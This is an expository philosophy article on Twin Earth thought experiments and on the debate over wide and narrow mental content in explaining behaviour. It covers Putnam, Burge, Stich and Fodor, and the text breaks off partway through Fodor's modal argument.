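# Twin Earth thought experiments and wide versus narrow explanation of behaviour

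## What are the Twin Earth cases, and what do "wide" and "narrow" mean?

Twin Earth cases are thought experiments in the philosophy of language and mind. Each describes two people who are exactly alike inside but live in different surroundings. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, published the best-known case in 1973 to attack a theory of what words mean, and within a few years other philosophers had applied it to thoughts. If two people can be exactly alike inside and still think different things, then what a person thinks depends partly on the world around them. This matters to psychology, which, like common sense, explains what people do by what they believe and want. Philosophers have since debated whether such explanations should mention only what is inside the head or may also mention the world outside it.

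### Two assumptions about meaning

Philosophers have long distinguished two senses of "meaning", extension and intension. The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Its intension is, roughly, the concept that goes with it. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, if every animal with one organ has the other, but different intensions. Putnam argued in *Meaning and Reference* (1973), and at much greater length in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), that the theory of meaning rested on two unchallenged assumptions. The first is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a particular psychological state. The second is that intension determines extension, so two terms with the same intension must be true of the same things.

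Together, these two assumptions imply that the state of a speaker's mind determines what his words are true of. This is true even if meanings are abstract objects, as the German logician Gottlob Frege held, because the speaker still has to grasp them, and grasping is something a single mind does. Putnam claimed that no notion of meaning satisfies both assumptions.

Putnam observed in the longer paper that traditional philosophers relied on what he named methodological solipsism, the rule that being in a genuine psychological state never requires anyone or anything to exist besides the person who is in it. Ordinary jealousy breaks this rule, because Anna can be jealous of Ben's regard for Carla only if Ben and Carla both exist. Putnam called states like this psychological states in the wide sense, and states that obey the rule psychological states in the narrow sense. A narrow version of jealousy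 would have to allow Anna to be jealous of her own hallucinations. He thought that reworking the concept in this way would be worthwhile only if narrow states have enough causal closure to help in stating psychological laws. He read the first assumption about meaning as a claim about narrow states. The assumption may be trivially true if "psychological state" is used more loosely, for anything psychologists study.

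### Oscar in 1750

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Some of its people speak English, but the liquid they call "water" is not H2O. It has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. XYZ fills the lakes and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same in both places. After analysing the liquid, they would report home that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

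Putnam then moved the date back to 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have discovered the difference. Oscar is a typical speaker of English on Earth. A man on Twin Earth is his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, and would say exactly what Oscar would say about "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word was still true of H2O and his duplicate's of XYZ, just as in 1950. The two men were in the same narrow psychological state, but their words had different extensions. So a speaker's narrow state does not determine what his words are true of, and one of the assumptions has to be given up.

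Putnam argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than covering anything watery until chemists restricted it. His argument is based on how people teach such a word. A man points at a glass and says that this liquid is called water. He assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what his neighbours call water, and if it turns out to hold gin, he does not want the lesson to stand. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. An Earthling of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This argument depends on the fact that the stuff in our lakes is not a mixture of H2O and XYZ. If it had been, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* the English word would have applied to both, and the two men's words would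 have had the same extension.

In a second version, aluminium and molybdenum trade places, and so do their names. Putnam supposes that only an expert could tell pans of one metal from pans of the other, so this time some people on each planet know the difference. His third example is set on Earth. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one was the same as his concept of the other, yet his word "elm" was true only of elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people in a community can recognise elms, or test gold, and everybody else relies on them when using the words. He concluded, "Cut the pie any way you like, 'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

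The slogan reflects Putnam's choice to say that, for words like "water", a difference in extension is itself a difference in meaning. He could instead have treated "water" like "I", which refers to a different person depending on who says it, although no one supposes that its meaning changes from speaker to speaker. Meanings would then stay in the head but would no longer determine extension. To see why he rejected this option, suppose the people of Twin Earth come to pronounce their word "quaxel". If "water" had the same meaning on both planets, then "water" and "quaxel" now have the same meaning although they name different liquids. By the same reasoning, one man's "elm" might mean the same as another man's "beech", which Putnam found too hard to believe.

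### From words to thoughts

So far this has all been about language. Applying it to the mind requires the notion of content. The content of a mental state is what the state represents as being so, and the state's truth or falsity depends on it. For example, the content of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions, and the belief is true if the substance does have that property under those conditions. Different kinds of mental state can have the same content, as when one person believes that it is raining and another hopes that it is.

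Putnam had let his readers suppose that the two Oscars had the same thoughts. Colin McGinn (1977) criticised him for applying his argument only to the meanings of words, and Tyler Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982) gave the fullest argument for extending it to thoughts. Burge's Earthling, Adam, says to himself that he hopes there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart says the same words to himself, but there is no water where the counterpart lives, and nobody there has a word for it. He hopes that there is some twater, Burge's word for XYZ, within twenty miles. The two hopes differ in more than the liquid they concern. Adam knows no chemistry, so he can hope for water without thinking of it as H2O. The word "water" in a report of his hope therefore indicates how he thinks of the liquid as well as which liquid it is.

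Burge needed that last point to answer an easy reply, that the twins might share one content, something like "the stuff around here", and apply it to two liquids. He agreed that this can happen in other cases. If Alfred looks at an apple and correctly believes it to be wholesome, and we replace it with one that looks the same but is rotten inside, his belief would be false but his state of mind would be no different, since he would be applying the same content to another object. Putnam had encouraged this reading of Twin Earth by claiming that "water" is indexical, that is, a word like "here" or "I" whose extension shifts with the context. Burge denied this because if Adam travels to Twin Earth, his word "here" refers to a new place, while his word "water" is still true of H2O and false of the liquid in the lakes there.

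### Burge's patient

Three years earlier, Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, had described a case that doesn't involve imaginary chemistry. In the first of its three steps, a man has many ordinary, mostly true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

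For the second step, imagine that the same man had lived a physically identical life in a different community. His body has the same history and diseases, he hears and makes the same sounds at the same times, and his aches feel the same. The only difference is that doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laymen there also apply the word "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

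In the third step, Burge concludes that the man in the second situation has no beliefs about arthritis. Nobody around him has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses some other belief, which may well be true. In the first situation he expresses a false belief with the same words, even though nothing inside him differs between the two situations.

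The social environment varies in this case, whereas the liquid in the lakes varied in the water story. Burge's argument also covers many more kinds of word than Putnam's, which concerned natural kinds such as metals and trees. Burge thought that almost any sort of word could replace "arthritis", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reproduces his list: names of artefacts, colour adjectives, words for social roles and historical styles, abstract nouns, and verbs of action and of movement. Later cases of the same pattern use sofas and contracts. The pattern requires only someone who half understands a word and will accept correction from people who understand it better.

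### The terms

Two thinkers are twins if they are exact internal duplicates in different surroundings. Burge's patient and the man he would have been in the other community count as twins, although the case involves no second planet. A content is narrow if the thinker's internal condition completely determines it, so that every twin shares it. A content is wide (some authors say "broad") if it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on narrow content compares the two kinds of content to properties of a penny. An exact copy of a penny must have the same shape, but it need not be in anybody's pocket. Narrow content is like the penny's shape, and wide content is like its being in a pocket.

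This test, which compares duplicates, has become the usual one. It differs slightly from the test used by Putnam, who asked whether a state presupposes the existence of anything else. Being the only person left alive does not presuppose that anyone else exists, so it would pass Putnam's test, but a twin with neighbours would not share that state.

A state is not wide merely because something outside caused it. Radiation can cause cancer, but the cancer is still an inner condition. A mosquito bite is wide because a mark counts as one only if a mosquito made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* notes that a surgeon might make an identical mark on the skin, and it would not be a mosquito bite. Knowledge is trivially wide, since nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. The dispute concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, whose contents do not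 have to be true.

Philosophers often express the contrast with the verb "supervene". On the definition used in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991), A supervenes on B if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The penny's shape supervenes on the arrangement of its metal, but its being in a pocket does not. Similarly, narrow content supervenes on the thinker's inner condition, but wide content does not.

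Externalism is the view that the content of at least some mental states is wide. For instance, an externalist holds that Oscar believes that water is wet but that his twin does not. In psychology, externalism allows explanations to use wide states, so Oscar's desire for water, described that way, may explain why he walks to the well. Individualism, a term that Burge coined, is the view that psychology should classify mental states only by features that twins share, so an individualist would classify Oscar's desire and his twin's as the same. Someone can be an individualist about psychology and still think that our ordinary reports of belief describe wide contents.

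The two men in the water story are not exact duplicates, because a human body is about 60 per cent water and Oscar's counterpart has drunk XYZ all his life. This matters because the argument needs the men to be the same inside, but it is easy to fix. Burge suggested using a word for something the men don't swallow, such as "aluminium" or "elm". The arthritis case doesn't have this problem, since the man's body and his diseases are the same in both situations. Water is still the standard example despite the flaw.

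### Those who refuse the cases

In a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 51.1 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another 20 per cent favoured internalism, the view that content is narrow, and 29 per cent gave some other answer. Many of those who want narrow content grant that ordinary content is wide and look for a second, narrow kind alongside it. Tim Crane, Gabriel Segal and Kent Bach take the more radical view that the cases don't show ordinary content to be wide.

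Crane objects to the third step of the arthritis story. He argues that because the patient has exactly the same dispositions in both situations, there is no reason to give him different concepts. In both, the patient has a concept that covers ailments of the joints and of the thigh ("tharthritis"), and he believes, truly, that he has tharthritis in his thigh. In the actual community, he just uses the wrong word for what he believes. Bach argues similarly that the odd inferences the patient draws about his disease are evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis.

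The patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, which is evidence against this. If he had believed all along that he had tharthritis, he could have kept his belief and just changed the word. But the Internet Encyclopedia notes that Burge never made clear how much a person must understand to have the concept of arthritis. It also notes that Burge allowed that someone who half understands a notion has another content too, one that roughly captures their understanding. If the patient has that other content anyway, an internalist will ask why we should also attribute the arthritis content to him. Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, argues that objections of this kind have many flaws and can't be repaired.

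Segal's quarrel is with Putnam's intuitions about natural kinds. Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, grants that names have wide content. If Mathilda's friend Mary has a duplicate on Twin Earth and Mathilda greets the duplicate as Mary, she is wrong, and she would be the first to admit it. With birds or liquids he finds no such agreement. He proposes that everyday concepts of natural things cover what he calls motleys, groups held together by features that people know or find salient and not by a hidden essence. "Tree" takes in palms, and "cat" in its loosest use takes in civets, whatever zoologists may find. If "water" is like that, Oscar's concept and his twin's both cover H2O and XYZ, and the twins think alike. (He has a separate argument, from concepts of things that do not exist, such as ghosts.)

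Segal also tried to find out what people without scientific schooling would say. He and the anthropologist Scott Atran told Maya villagers in Yucatán about birds in a distant land that look, move and sound exactly like the local chachalacas but do not come from the same ancestors, and asked whether these birds were chachalacas. Twenty people said yes, 17 said no and four said maybe. Segal takes this to favour motleys, though he admits that it is an anecdote from a pilot study. Since 17 people gave the answer one would expect on Putnam's view, the result is better evidence that the intuition is not universal than that the rival account is right.

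Other critics attack the set-up. Peter Unger suggested in 1984 that XYZ might be a kind of water. Burge had dismissed that idea two years earlier, because anyone who holds it must say the same about aluminium, helium and the rest, which he thought completely implausible. More recently Miller, in *'Water' and 'Water'*, has objected that Putnam gives no good reason to count the sounds on the two planets as one word. If they are two words, the Oscars know different words and so are not in the same psychological state. An internalist could not easily welcome this result, because the Oscars are still duplicates inside, so knowing a word would itself be a wide state.

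Suppose that Putnam and Burge are right about thoughts all the same. Oscar then wants water and his twin wants twater, yet the two walk to their wells and lower their buckets with exactly the same movements. If the twins differ in thought but not in movement, what explains the movement?​

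## Why do the twins seem to show that psychology should be narrow?

The simplest answer is that the movement comes from something the two men share, and if Burge is right, they do not share their desires. A science of behaviour would then have to explain the walk to the well without mentioning those desires, or at least without describing them in a way that makes them differ. The American philosophers Stephen Stich and Jerry Fodor developed this thought into arguments that psychology should be narrow, but they disagreed about whether a narrow psychology would still be about beliefs.

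### A replica takes your place

Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, questioned what he called the belief-desire thesis, the expectation that a scientific psychology will explain what people do by what they believe and want. In his example, Jones is watching television with a lottery ticket in his hand and suddenly rushes to the phone. He believes that he has won and must contact the lottery commission promptly, and he wants his money. For the thesis to be true, these states must have caused him to run, and there must also be laws that connect beliefs and desires with actions. Those laws must be about beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

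Stich thought that this conflicts with a rule most psychologists follow, which he called the principle of psychological autonomy. According to the principle, a theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that a person shares with every atom-for-atom replica of himself. These properties must supervene on the person's current, internal physical state, which excludes his history and surroundings. A year later, Burge called this view individualism.

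In 1978 Stich mostly took the principle for granted, remarking that he had yet to find a psychologist who did not think it obviously true. He gave a reason for it in later work. Suppose kidnappers take a man away while he sleeps and leave an exact replica in his bed. The replica gets up, goes to the man's job and answers to his name, and nobody notices. Whatever the man had and the replica lacks seems to make no difference to behaviour.

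1. If an exact replica took a person's place, the behaviour would go on as before.
2. So a psychology that explains behaviour may use only properties that the person and the replica share.
3. A person and his replica often have different beliefs, as we ordinarily describe beliefs.
4. So beliefs of these kinds have no place in a psychology that explains behaviour.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, the principle of autonomy. Stich made it plausible with examples of knowledge and memory. Jones believes that there is no greatest prime number, so he writes this in an exam. He would write the same answer whether he knew it or had picked it up from somebody who was only guessing. Similarly, a new replica of someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television cannot remember watching them, but he seems to himself to remember and will talk about them just as the original does.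 Stich regarded knowing and remembering as hybrids of a purely psychological state and some further fact about the world, and he thought that psychology needs only the psychological state.

These examples support the principle less than they seem to. If we set aside the truth of what Jones knows and how he learned it, we are left with an ordinary belief that explains his answer. But it is not obvious that anything similar is left of a belief about water if we set aside the believer's surroundings.

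For the third step, Stich assumed that two beliefs must be different if one is true and the other false. He then described four pairs of duplicates whose beliefs differ in this way:

- Stich believes, truly, that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. A replica made a moment ago would say the same, but he has never tasted any wine.
- Technicians freeze Stich, store him in Iceland for a century or two and thaw him out in exactly his earlier condition. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby, and he is now wrong about both.
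- Stich believes that the philosopher Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska. His double on a distant planet uses the same words about a local philosopher who comes from South Dakota.
- In 1700, an ancestor of Stich's hears that lizards dissolve in water, which is false. His double hears the same story on a planet where the liquid is XYZ, and some lizards do dissolve in XYZ.

Only the last pair depends on Putnam's judgement about words for natural kinds. Someone who agrees with Segal that Oscar and his twin have the same concept of water must still deal with the other three pairs.

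The assumption about truth is easier to resist. Critics pointed out to Stich that if Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say that they have the same belief, even though at most one of them is right. Stich replied in an appendix that it is just as natural to say that their beliefs differ, so we cannot settle the matter by intuition. He relied instead on theories that treat a belief as a relation to an abstract object, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. The conflict he sees between autonomy and belief therefore arises only if we understand beliefs in that way.

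He concluded that his argument weakened the case for the belief-desire thesis but did not refute it. The thesis gets much of its appeal from everyday explanations like the one about Jones, so there is much less reason to accept it if a large class of these cannot become part of science. But there may still be psychological laws about other beliefs.

Stich also considered the reply that each wide belief consists of a narrow belief, which twins share, and some relation to the surroundings. He granted that twins share some psychological state that helps to determine what they believe. But he doubted that this state is a belief, because it accompanies a true belief in one twin and a false belief in the other, and beliefs about different people or places. On its own, the state therefore seems to have no truth value and to be about nothing.

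### The computer that dreamed of blocks

Fodor's first argument came from a theory about how thinking works. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (Fodor, 1980), he recommended the rule that Putnam had criticised. Fodor assumed that to believe or want something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence-like representation in the mind. He added that mental processes are computations, which work on these representations by their form alone. A program that puts names in alphabetical order, for example, compares letters and gives the same result whether or not the people named exist. Fodor called this restriction the formality condition. He admitted that he could not define form precisely, except by saying that it excludes semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning.

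Fodor illustrated the condition with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It appeared to arrange blocks on request, report where they were, remember where they had been and discuss its plans in something close to English. There were no blocks, but the programmer had given the computer's memory the data it would have held if there had been. If the program had beliefs, they were all false, and this made no difference to how it ran. Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He similarly thought of the senses as devices that write symbols into a store. The computations that follow would be the same if a deceiving demon typed in those symbols.

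Applied to the twins, the argument has this form.

1. Mental processes are computations on inner representations.
2. Computations respond only to the form of representations, and not to what they stand for or whether they are true.
3. Twins have inner representations of the same form.
4. So the same mental processes go on in both twins, and a psychology that explains behaviour by these processes should classify their states as the same.

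The argument depends mainly on its first premise, that thinking is computation. The second is close to a definition of computation as Fodor understood it, and the third is true because twins are internal duplicates. But the first is an empirical claim, and Fodor said that his case for the formality condition was largely not a proof. Fodor assumed that the psychological theories of his time could be perfected, and he allowed that this might be wrong.

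He supported the condition with everyday explanations. If we know that John wants to meet the girl next door, and that this is how he thinks of her, we can predict that he will call on his neighbour. If we know only that the girl he wants to meet lives next door, we can predict very little, because he may think that she lives in Latvia. Likewise, Oedipus courts a woman he thinks of as Jocasta, but would not court her if he thought of her as his mother. So explanations of behaviour have to mention how a person represents a thing as well as which thing it is.

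An externalist can accept all of this, since on Burge's view a wide description of a hope for water also indicates how the person thinks of the liquid. Fodor needed a case in which the way of thinking is the same and only the object differs. In his example, Sam and Misha each believe that he himself is ill. One may be right and the other wrong, so by Stich's test they have different beliefs. Fodor replied that we also need a sense in which they have the same belief, because otherwise we could not explain why they do the same things. He thought that our intuitions call for both ways of counting beliefs, and that psychology should explain behaviour using the one on which Sam and Misha share a belief.

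Fodor also suspected that no mind could work in any other way. A person who is wrong about the weather will obey one of the instructions "do this if it is raining" and "do this if you believe that it is raining", and disobey the other. But the only way to try to follow the first is to follow the second. Fodor compared the first instruction to the advice to buy low and sell high, which is clear but not much help.

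Finally, Fodor used Putnam's example against wide psychology. Such a psychology would need laws connecting thinkers with the things they think about, and it would have to describe those things in terms that can appear in laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" would not do as a description of salt, and Fodor thought that even "salt" would not. The psychologist needs a term like "NaCl", which comes from chemistry. So wide psychology would have to wait until all the other sciences were complete, which Fodor suggested would mean waiting forever. This argument concerns what is practical, and it depends on a strict view of laws. By the same standard, biologists could not have studied how animals deal with their food and predators until chemists had fully described both.

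### The astronaut and the coin

Fodor's second argument, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), starts from a general view about how every science classifies things and does not depend on any theory of how the mind works. According to Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation*, individualism gets much of its plausibility from general views of this kind, about causation and explanation.

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, which are their capacities to bring about effects.
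2. To compare the causal powers of two things, we have to compare their effects in the same contexts.
3. In the same contexts, the twins' mental states would have the same effects.
4. So a scientific psychology should classify the twins' mental states as the same.

The argument depends most on its second premise, known as the cross-context test. Without it, the twins appear to have different causal powers, because Oscar's desire leads to a bucket of water and his twin's leads to a bucket of XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the test with an astronaut. On the Moon she can easily lift a 100-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot lift. This does not make her stronger, because the Moon's gravity is much weaker. To compare their strength, we would have to put them in the same place. The twins must also be compared in the same place. If Oscar were on Twin Earth, his bucket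 would come up full of XYZ, and if his twin were on Earth, he would draw water.

Fodor drew from this the general principle that a thing's causal powers supervene on its own fine structure, which for mental states is the structure of the brain. A simpler reason to believe the principle is that causes act locally, so the surroundings can affect what someone does only by first affecting his body. Burge accepts that causes act locally but denies that this makes psychology narrow.

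Fodor used a coin to show what goes wrong when a classification ignores causal powers. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle when his dime is heads up, and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the dime changes every particle from one kind to the other. He said that a physics that used these kinds would be "mad", because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can do. He thought that a psychology that classifies the twins' desires as different kinds makes the same mistake.

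An externalist might answer that the desires do have different effects, because one leads to a request for water and the other to a request for twater. Fodor replied that a believer in H-particles could make the same defence, by saying that H-particles cause H-particle interactions and T-particles cause T-particle interactions. Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* accepts this reply, since effects can differ when their contexts differ, even if their causes do not. But in Egan's view, H-particles are useless because they explain nothing that ordinary physics does not already explain, not because they depend on something far away. To find out whether wide mental states are equally useless, we would have to look at how psychologists use them in explanations, because we cannot settle the question in advance from a general principle about science.

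Fodor's own views give some support to Egan here. He agreed that sciences often classify things by their relations to other things. A planet, for instance, has to orbit a star, and this matters to astronomers because a body's orbit affects what it can collide with. So wide content may be relevant to causal powers even though it depends on the surroundings. Fodor needed a further reason to compare wanting water with being an H-particle rather than with being a planet, and he proposed a more complicated criterion in 1991.

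Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, argues that Fodor confused two claims. Crawford accepts the first, that the differences Putnam and Burge describe do not affect the causal powers of mental states. He thinks Fodor failed to establish the second, that those powers supervene on the structure of the brain. Crawford still concludes that the twins belong to the same psychological kind, so one can reject the second claim and agree with Fodor about the twins.

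Fodor also borrowed an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which a psychologist studies why people like the foods they do. Two duplicates grow up in communities that use the word "brisket" for different meats, and each says that he likes brisket. If their preferences differ, as Burge's view implies, the psychologist must include linguistic community, along with genes and early training, among the things that account for differences in taste. Fodor thought this absurd. An externalist could reply that the community helps to determine which preference a man has without causing him to have it, much as a wedding can make someone a brother-in-law without changing his body. This removes the absurdity, although the psychologist might still have no use for preferences distinguished in this way.

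Some philosophers, including Mahdavi and Zakeri in *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism*, still defend the cross-context test. But as Egan points out, the test can show that two things have the same causal powers only if we already know which effects count as the same. Suppose Oscar arrives on Twin Earth and lowers a bucket into his twin's well. The bucket comes up full of XYZ, just as it would for his twin. On Burge's view, however, Oscar was trying to get water and has failed, whereas his twin would have succeeded. The third premise is therefore true if the effects are bodily movements and what happens to the bucket, but open to dispute if they include what each man has done.

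### What happens to content?

If one of these arguments works, Stich and Fodor would draw different lessons from it. For Stich, the states that twins share do not represent anything, so a science limited to them would not appeal to content and would exclude most everyday explanations by belief and desire. Fodor wanted to keep content, but in a narrow form. In 1980 he suggested that whenever a difference in content affects behaviour, the representations also differ in form. Psychologists could then describe states by their content, even though the processes responded only to form. Fodor admitted that this was harder to argue for than the formality condition.

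Fodor later explained the disagreement by distinguishing the laws of psychology from the mechanisms behind them. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but the mechanism is genetic, and a description of it need not mention height. In the same way, Fodor thought, the laws of psychology can mention content even though the mechanisms are computational. The comparison shows how content and form could both have a place in one science, but it leaves open what content the twins share, which is harder to specify than height. The shared content cannot be that water is wet, since on Putnam's and Burge's view only one of the twins believes that. Fodor tried for some years to describe it before he changed his mind.

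Putnam drew neither lesson. He thought narrow states were worth bothering with only if they were causally closed, which means, roughly, that they mostly cause and result from one another, so that psychologists can state laws about them without constantly mentioning anything else. He doubted that they are, and cited "three centuries of failure" by psychologies of the inner mind as evidence. Fodor replied that these failures must include everybody from Locke and Kant to Freud and Chomsky, and that he would be glad to have failures like theirs.

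Putnam's evidence is weak, because a research programme can fail for many reasons, but his question is good. The replica and the computer suggest at most that a person's inner state, together with whatever reaches his senses, determines his next movement. Fetching water takes many movements. Oscar may find that the rope has frayed or that the well is dry, and what he thinks next depends on what he finds. Fodor could treat each discovery as a new symbol that enters the store through the senses. But if new symbols arrive at every step, laws about narrow states alone may not predict much of what Oscar does over an afternoon. Psychologists would have to try to state such laws to find out whether they work, because twins moving alike does not settle the question.

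## Do the twins behave in the same way?

Whether two people do the same thing depends on how we describe what they do. Suppose that Oscar and his twin each sit at a table, lift a glass and drink. Here are three descriptions of what Oscar does:

- His arm moves along a certain path at a certain speed.
- He drinks from the glass.
- He drinks water.

Any duplicate of Oscar would move his arm as Oscar does, provided that nothing blocked it. Drinking from a glass also requires a glass, and a duplicate looking at a hologram of one would make the same movement but close his fingers on air. Oscar and his twin both drink from a glass only because there is one on each table. Only Oscar drinks water, because his twin's glass contains XYZ. We can call a description of behaviour narrow if every duplicate would satisfy it, and wide if it depends partly on surroundings or history. Of these three descriptions,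 only that of the arm movement is narrow.

"He drinks water" may describe only which liquid Oscar swallows, but it usually also suggests what he is trying to do. On Burge's view, the twins differ in this respect too, because only Oscar is trying to drink water. When a description includes what somebody is trying to do, as this one usually does, philosophers call it intentional.

Stich, in his replica argument, and Fodor, in his argument from causal powers, both assume that the twins behave alike. This is plausible for arm movements, but an externalist will deny it for actions such as drinking water or trying to.

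### The replica that could not sell a car

Stich noticed this problem himself. Pei (2002), in *Mental States and Psychological Explanation*, retells an example from Stich's 1983 book. You have agreed to sell your car to a friend, but kidnappers take you and your replica goes to the meeting. The replica signs the documents and accepts the cheque, moving exactly as you would have, and the friend suspects nothing. But the replica has not sold the car, because it never owned it. Pei adds that if you promise to help Ann with her term paper and your replica helps her instead, the replica has not kept a promise, since it never made one.

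Stich responded that psychologists should explain behaviour only under descriptions that a replica would also satisfy, so they should explain the movement of the pen but not the sale. He pointed out that every science has to choose a vocabulary for what it explains, and that nobody should expect psychology to explain behaviour under every description we can think of.

This is a sensible way to treat the car sale, which requires both certain movements and a history of ownership. Ownership is a legal matter, so the replica can fail to sell the car without anything being wrong with its mind. Oscar's attempt to get water is harder to divide up. If we ignore that his lakes contain H2O, we are left with either his movements or some aim he shares with his twin, and we would still need to say what that aim is.

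Behaviour is better described in terms of acts than movements alone. As Pei notes, two people can both sell a car while making quite different movements. Thirsty people may lift a cup with either hand, suck on a straw or kneel beside a stream. To explain why they drink, a psychologist has to treat these as one kind of behaviour, even though the movements have little in common.

The restriction does not make the argument formally circular, because the principle of autonomy is about the states that explain behaviour, while the restriction is about the behaviour to be explained. But if the only reason for ignoring the sale is that a replica could not have made it, anyone who doubts the principle will doubt the restriction too. The exam example in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* has the same difficulty. If Jones had lacked knowledge, he would still have written the same words,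 but he would not have shown the examiner that he knew the answer.

Pei concludes that Stich has no general argument for the restriction and that the practice of psychologists does not support it. Stich (2011) partly agrees. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, he grants that he offered little support for the principle and recalls that the argument attracted a fair amount of attention, "very little of it favorable". According to Pei, Stich repudiated the argument in 1996.

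Pei also describes a better reason for Stich's view. A man sees Lorraine, recognises her and says "Hi, Lorraine". If a hologram had stimulated his eyes in the same way, he would have been in the same inner state and made the same sounds. Once we know his inner state, we can explain the sounds without knowing whether Lorraine was there. This is a good reason to explain movements narrowly, but not to explain only movements, because the man who speaks to a hologram has not greeted Lorraine.

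### Reaching for a cup

One reply to Stich accepts that psychology should explain movements, but adds that movements are related to other things. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup 30 cm to her left. We can ask why her arm moved along the path it did, and we can also ask why it moved to where the cup was. The answer to the second question should also explain why she would have reached 40 cm to her left if the cup had been there.

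The philosopher Christopher Peacocke thinks that explanations of such relational facts have to mention content. In *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, Figdor (2008) lists him among those who use content to explain relational or intentional properties of events. In *Computation as Involving Content*, Peacocke (1999) claims that only computational explanations that involve content can answer certain "how" questions. In the case of the cup, the explanation would be that the woman wants the cup and sees where it is. This explanation would also hold if the cup were at 40 cm, because she would then have seen it there.

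Another explanation mentions only the state of her brain as she starts to move. In that state, her brain sends signals to her muscles, which move her hand 30 cm to the left. This explains the path of her arm, but not why there was a cup at the end of it. Suppose the cup were at 40 cm, but a prism bent the light so that her eyes received exactly what they receive from a cup at 30 cm. Her brain would be in the same state, and her hand would come down 10 cm short.

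An individualist can match the wide explanation by adding a rule about how cups affect brains. For each distance within reach, light from a cup at that distance puts the woman into a particular inner state, which moves her hand the same distance. Together with the cup's position, this rule explains why she reached the cup and what she would have done if it had been elsewhere. The individualist can say that optics explains how the cup affects the brain, and that psychology begins once the light reaches her eyes.

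An externalist will suspect that this is the wide explanation split into two parts. If psychologists group the inner states by the distances that normally produce them, they are already using the surroundings to classify those states. If they group them only by inner features, their theory stays narrow, but it has to draw on optics even to explain why people reach for what they see. The individualist can accept this, since one science often relies on another.

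The case for wide content has a further gap. The woman with the prism may also see the cup as being 30 cm to her left, and be wrong. If so, the content of what she sees is narrow, and the two situations differ only in whether that content is true. Explaining relational behaviour therefore requires some mention of the world, but not necessarily wide content.

Crawford (2012), in *De Re and De Dicto Explanation of Action*, defends a related way of using relations to explain actions. We sometimes report which thing a thought is about without saying how the person thinks of it. Fodor's example of John and the girl next door suggested that such reports explain very little. Crawford replies that they do explain actions, but serve a different purpose from reports of how a person thinks, so philosophers who found them useless were judging them by the wrong standard.

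In a second argument, reported in Egan's *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, Peacocke claims that psychology must explain people's thoughts as well as their behaviour, and perhaps thoughts primarily, and that states without content cannot explain states that have it. If he is right, psychologists could have different things to explain about the twins even if the twins behaved alike in every respect. But this does not show that the content must be wide, because narrow content, if it exists, could explain thoughts too.

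### Fodor's argument from conceptual truth

Even in the same surroundings, the twins behave differently under some descriptions. Fodor admitted this in *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991). Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Content and Context* (1994), quotes him as saying that wherever he and his twin speak, he requests water and his twin requests twater. David Braun had already argued in his dissertation, *Content and Psychological Explanation* (1987), that such differences matter to psychology, and that the twins' mental states differ in causal power partly because they tend to have effects with different intentional properties. Fodor needed a new reason to reject this conclusion.

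His reason is easier to see with the mosquito bite and the surgeon's identical mark. It would be odd to list, among the things a mosquito can do, the power to make bites rather than identical marks that are not bites. The difference comes from what we mean by "bite". Fodor thought that a thought about water makes an act water-directed in much the same way. In outline, his argument is this:

1. Oscar has a thought about water, and his twin has a thought about twater. As a result, Oscar drills for water and his twin drills for twater.
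2. The difference between the thoughts is responsible for the difference between the acts. If Oscar's thought had been about twater, he would have been drilling for twater.
3. A difference between causes is a difference in causal power, in virtue of producing a certain difference in effects, only if the link between the two differences is not a conceptual truth.
4. It is a conceptual truth that thoughts which differ only in being about water or twater lead to acts which differ only in being directed at water or twater.
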